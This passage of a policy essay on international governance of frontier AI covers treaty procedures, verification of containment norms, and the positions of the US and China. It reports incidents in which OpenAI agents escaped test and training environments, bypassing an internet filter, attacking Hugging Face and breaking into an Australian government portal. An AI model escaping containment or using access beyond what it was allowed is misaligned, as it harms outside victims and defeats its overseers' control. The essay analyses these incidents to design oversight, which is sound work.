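The same decision would have to start both tracks. In 2015 the parties to the nuclear safety convention adopted a declaration instead of an amendment, and they never returned to the amendment. If the forum had started the objection period in October 2026, opponents could have stopped the binding norm only by objecting openly, not by citing the commitment as a reason to wait.

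The separate annex matters because members cannot rewrite a text during the objection period without starting again. They could still use a year of reports to improve the methods. An adjustment agreed in October 2027 could take effect in April 2028 if the forum used the Montreal Protocol's six-month period.

California's law on safety frameworks might also have given the commitment some legal effect. If OpenAI had written the commitment into its framework, the state could have enforced it well before April 2028, at least until OpenAI published a revised framework.

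OpenAI acted without waiting for a norm. In August it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A forum would have made the most difference to other developers, which had not suffered the same embarrassment but might have been running similar tests.

### Rules written for the last incident

The norm in this example would not have covered OpenAI's next reported escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A norm written in response to the July attack might well have covered only agents under test, and its drafters would have had no obvious reason to include agents in training until September.

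A broader duty covering any unreleased agent would have included both cases, but it would have been harder to agree on because it would have affected everyday work inside every company. A broad clause modelled on the chemical weapons convention's general ban could require developers to keep unreleased agents from gaining unauthorised access to any outside system, with particular settings covered in the annex.

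Incidents can also draw attention away from dangers that have not yet caused any. A forum that met early after every break-in might spend its time on network filters and neglect dangers such as the theft of a dangerous system. Regular sessions with an agenda based on a scientific assessment would help correct this, which is a reason to keep them even if early sessions became common.

### Fast changes can loosen a norm

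A procedure that lets a forum tighten a norm in six months can let it loosen the norm just as quickly. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used adjustments both to tighten and to loosen limits. A forum on frontier AI would face heavy pressure to loosen its norms, because a relaxed limit could be worth billions of dollars to a developer and a new government might have promised to remove restrictions.

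A forum could make safety limits harder to relax than to tighten. It could tighten a limit by a two-thirds vote at any session, but relax one only by a larger majority at a yearly meeting, after an expert assessment. A similar hurdle has helped to keep the whaling moratorium in place, though Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission. States may also refuse strict limits in the first place if they expect that a mistaken limit would be hard to correct.

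Scher and colleagues require consensus for amendments that tighten or loosen the rules, but allow quick temporary changes where delay would be dangerous. This is a reasonable compromise for a forum with two members. In a larger forum, a single member could end an emergency restriction after thirty days by blocking its extension, so the members would do better to decide on extensions by majority vote.

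### Checking compliance from outside

Whether states can tell if others are complying with a norm depends on what the norm regulates. A limit on training is comparatively easy to check because training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare and open to inspection any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Council could also send inspectors to a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. Hidden research on better algorithms would be harder to find, and Scher and colleagues admit that a small project using ordinary computers might escape notice.

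A containment norm is even harder to verify. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show whether a test inside it is connected to the internet. A developer could also change the test's settings in the 24 hours before inspectors arrived. Inspectors could read activity logs or try to break out of the test environment themselves, but they would need regular access to a company's most sensitive work.

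Inspection results would also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An inspection would also soon be out of date, because a test environment that contained one generation of agents might not contain the next.

Victims can provide some evidence, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But this works only when an escape causes damage that someone outside the company notices. Otherwise, a forum would depend on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and offering them asylum.

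## Frontier AI norms without the United States or China

The Paris appeal of November 2026 went ahead without the governments of the United States and China, where companies build most frontier AI systems. Neither government refuses all cooperation on AI safety, so a new forum's prospects depend partly on which commitments each has accepted and which it has rejected.

### The American position

In November President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen, a meeting of Pacific economies, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". In the same speech he called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

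Two months earlier, on 2 September, G20 ministers had backed milder, non-binding guidelines that his officials had proposed and negotiated. Under *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), governments should apply their existing rules for each sector to new technology where they can, and write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle. The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while allowing for international discussions. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles, according to Business Standard. The G20's leaders are due to consider them in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

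Business Standard also reports that the principles urge governments to avoid creating new bodies to regulate AI, but no such clause appears in the principles or in the G20 ministers' statement (2026) that accompanied them. Before the meeting, a White House official had said that Washington would press members not to set up such bodies (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Under one principle, governments should update their rules when "evolving technical capabilities" show that the old ones no longer fit, and a government that wanted stricter rules for frontier AI could quote it.

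The United States also leads an AI group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. By June 2026 the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine of its partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, coercion and "undue access, influence, or control", according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The signatories are more concerned with who can obtain the technology than with how safely companies build it, though one of the five proposed working groups covers AI security and resilience.

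At home, the administration has a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists all the dates. The administration therefore accepts some AI commitments, as long as they are voluntary or it has a leading part in writing them. It seems to object to a forum in which other states could tighten the rules for American companies.

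### The Chinese position

China objected to the San Francisco declaration the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not form "exclusive groupings". She wanted all parties to develop and govern AI together. China has acted on this position by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

China's suspicion of safety rules is harder to document from official statements. In early September a social media account affiliated with CCTV, the state broadcaster, accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. According to Business Standard, the post singled out Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. The post is consistent with Beijing's official complaints about chips, though it was not a government statement. On 17 November China threatened countermeasures against new American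 rules that would stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

Both governments also turned down a text on military AI in February 2026. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on responsible military use of AI, 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed non-binding principles, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which relays a Reuters report. The principles cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and openness about oversight where possible. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine were among the signatories. Officials at the summit described a dilemma in which a country that restrained itself could fall behind rivals that did not.

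### What the two governments do together

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than in larger groups. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

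Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue by November. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share technology while the country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

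The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and added little in writing. In its account, China called for closer coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent was more specific on television, saying the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). Neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. If Bessent is right, the two leaders accepted in private something close to the principle of human responsibility that their governments had declined to sign in February. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans would control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

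Trump went further the next day, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

The incident channel does not appear to work yet. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that it was not operational and that the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. The channel's scope and operation remained unclear after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

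An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* raised two of the questions that the governments still have to settle: what counts as an incident, and who sits at each end of the line. The attack on Hugging Face in July suggests another, because OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington could not have sent a warning during that week, because OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible. A useful channel would therefore also let the victim's government ask whether the other side recognised the attack, and require the other side to ask its developers quickly.

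### Is a forum without them worth starting?

A government deciding whether to join such a forum has good reason for doubt. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China. A norm binds only those that accept it, and other states have little prospect of persuading two such powerful governments. If this is right, the members would spend years writing rules for companies that do not build the systems they are worried about.

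The claim about location is largely true. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) says that Britain, though among the more serious contenders, cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. But companies can make promises that their governments have not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris appeal, although the United States did not. On 4 December, executives from those three companies, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers do not intend them to shape regulation.

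The companies' promises at home are more useful to a forum. By the end of December, the signatories of the White House accord are to announce controls that keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This commitment is close to the containment norm in the worked case of the escaped agents. A forum could ask those companies to publish comparable accounts of their controls, which would require much less of them than a new commitment.

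A company can keep its promises only as long as its government allows it to. In June the United States temporarily barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for European allies as well as rivals. If a forum's testers had been examining those models from London or Paris, the ban could have stopped them partway through. Company commitments also leave out much of Chinese development. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but one developer's signature gives a forum little to rely on.

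### Reaching developers through markets and chips

Under treaty law, a norm generally binds only its participants, but governments can still regulate what foreign companies sell in their territory. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A forum that includes the EU could build on this by agreeing on one set of tests for several large markets.

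Market rules are weakest against systems that companies keep for internal use, which pose some of the worst risks. If a company trains a dangerous system and never puts it on the market, a foreign regulator has no sale to block. The regulator can threaten to restrict the company's other products, but it would be pressuring a large company over conduct that the regulator cannot see.

Chips offer a different kind of leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan. The recent American restrictions suggest how much access to chips matters. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian site Fraza, the Chinese developer Zhipu may have to delay its next flagship model from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its large models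 to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

These delays are evidence that chip controls can slow a developer, but persuading its government is harder. The Chinese government responded with threats, and the consensus among Chinese commentators is that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Using this leverage would also create problems for a new forum. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all belong to Pax Silica, so they would be pressuring the United States with a supply chain they had promised to protect alongside it. The Netherlands is also reluctant to give up ASML's sales. The National reports Dutch opposition to a proposed measure against China, and the Dutch would presumably be no more willing to lose American customers.

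Partial membership can still reduce the risk of a disaster that a single careless developer could cause. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 18%. If four of the ten follow rules that halve their own risk, the chance falls to about 15%; if all ten do, it falls to just under 10%. The four developers therefore achieve about two-fifths of the possible reduction. This differs from the dike example, where partial effort achieves nothing.

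These figures are invented, and they may overstate the forum's benefit, because the developers most willing to join may already be the careful ones. If the four that joined began at 1% and halved that, the total risk would fall only from about 15% to 13%. The case for starting without everyone is stronger than the weakest-link argument implies, but most of the risk would still come from developers outside the forum.

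### Can outsiders change their minds?

Trump's APEC speech is good evidence that they will not do so soon. Others have tried to pressure the United States before, for example over airline emissions, but they mostly backed down.

But the American position on AI has changed. The administration refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris in 2025 but signed the one in New Delhi a year later. Then, within two days in November 2026, it went from rejecting "globalist" regulation to announcing guardrails with China. KJZZ links the November change to growing technology outages in the United States, which had already led Trump to replace his cyber director. Some members of Congress want to go much further. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for a pause in advanced AI development. This evidence suggests that domestic problems have influenced US policy more than foreign persuasion has.

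A forum has reason to keep a text ready because a government that wants to act after a serious incident can join an existing set of tests and reporting rules in weeks, but could take years to negotiate its own. The forum would need to let newcomers join the current version without renegotiating it, and to explain in advance which parts a large newcomer could try to change. Otherwise the first major state to apply might demand a weaker text as a condition of joining and then stay out anyway, as the United States did with the Law of the Sea.

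China might be easier to attract than the United States, since it says it wants all parties to take part. Beijing would find it hard to call a forum exclusive if the forum had invited China and published its membership rules. A forum of American allies that shared chip restrictions as well as safety tests would find that charge much harder to rebut.

### Retaliation, relocation and rival rules

The United States has already used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that large American companies oppose. A forum that charged American developers a fee or restricted their sales would probably face the same pressure. Britain and Japan might give way before France did, because they are closely tied to the United States in defence and have just signed the San Francisco declaration. Rules that several American companies have already accepted in public are less likely to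 provoke retaliation, because Washington would find it harder to defend its companies against a test that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to take.

A strict coalition could also drive away the few frontier developers it has. Mistral could move its largest training runs out of France, and Google could move work from London to California. Trump's policy would give American companies another reason to move work to the United States. On 20 November he said he would not let them build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. It is unclear how he would enforce this. If he did, a coalition would have fewer large American data centres to inspect on its territory, but American companies would also find it harder to escape American rules by moving to a country with none.

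Fraza expects Chinese developers to look for computing power in Europe as well as from Chinese chip makers. European governments could then require a safety report from any company that rents a large cluster, including a Chinese one. The United States would still have a say over access to clusters that use American chips.

Rival sets of rules are already forming. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Pax Silica groups a different set of countries around American technology. The two are not yet closed blocs, since Kazakhstan is a founder of China's new organisation and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica.

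Secrecy may be the more immediate problem. The San Francisco declaration covers knowledge essential to AI supply chains if "hostile actors" could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage from it. That might well include the results of a test that shows how a frontier model can attack a power grid. Britain or Japan could then find it hard to share such results in a forum with Chinese members, who would need them to judge whether a safety norm was strict enough. A forum would have to separate test methods, which all members could see, from results that explain how to do harm.

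### Three ways to begin

States could start with a coalition, wait for the United States and China to reach their own agreement, or begin with a forum open to every country and accept weak norms at first. Each route needs its own test of success, because membership can grow and summits can be well attended even when a norm has no effect.

| Route | What exists in December 2026 | Who can block a revision | Early sign that it works |
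| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition first | The Paris appeal and a British plan for 2027 | Only the coalition's members | Developers from outside the coalition take its tests, and it publishes comparable results |
| United States and China first | A dialogue, a planned incident channel and a promise of "joint guardrails" | Either government | One side warns the other of a real incident before the news breaks |
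| Universal forum | The UN Dialogue, which has no negotiated text | Any state, if the forum works by consensus | A revision makes a state with frontier developers change its conduct |

Britain is the most likely organiser of a coalition. Its government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas in Miami. The British summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20* (2026). The G20 is poorly suited to this because it includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so either could keep a strict text out of the final declaration. Objecting governments could also cite the Carolina Principles on national sovereignty. To get around this, Britain could use the presidency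 to gather support, then open a separate text for signature, with its own schedule of meetings.

Getting the text signed would be easier than making the coalition work. The coalition should count as working only if at least two of the leading American developers submit their newest systems to a common test, it then revises that test on a date set beforehand, and it keeps its members after the first American threat. If its rules required only what developers were already doing, full compliance would be little evidence of success.

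An agreement between the United States and China would cover the most development with the fewest signatures. It is the best route for norms on securing or containing the most dangerous systems, where a large gap in coverage matters most. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that he thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon. Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the sensible point to The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to intervene.

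The channel would need a written definition of an incident, named officials on duty at both ends, and a rehearsal before its first real use. The promised guardrails would need a published text and a review date, or there would be nothing to revise when the next generation of systems arrived. The bilateral route also leaves out third countries. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal in 2026, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not include Australia. The two governments could fix this fairly easily by agreeing to pass warnings on to any country affected.

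A universal forum would have the broadest legitimacy and give a voice to countries that use frontier AI but do not build it. The Carolina Principles show that the United States, China and Russia can endorse the same text on emerging technology if it requires little of them. Supporters of weak first norms hope they will be strengthened quickly, as the ozone treaties were. The cyber norms are a less encouraging precedent because they have not changed.

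The ozone parties had a particular chemical to cut and growing evidence of the harm it did. A universal AI forum would need a similarly specific goal, such as a duty to report when an AI system breaks into another organisation's computers. If its members have not agreed on one such duty after two or three yearly meetings, and the United States is still staying away, governments that want stricter norms would do better to put their effort into a coalition.
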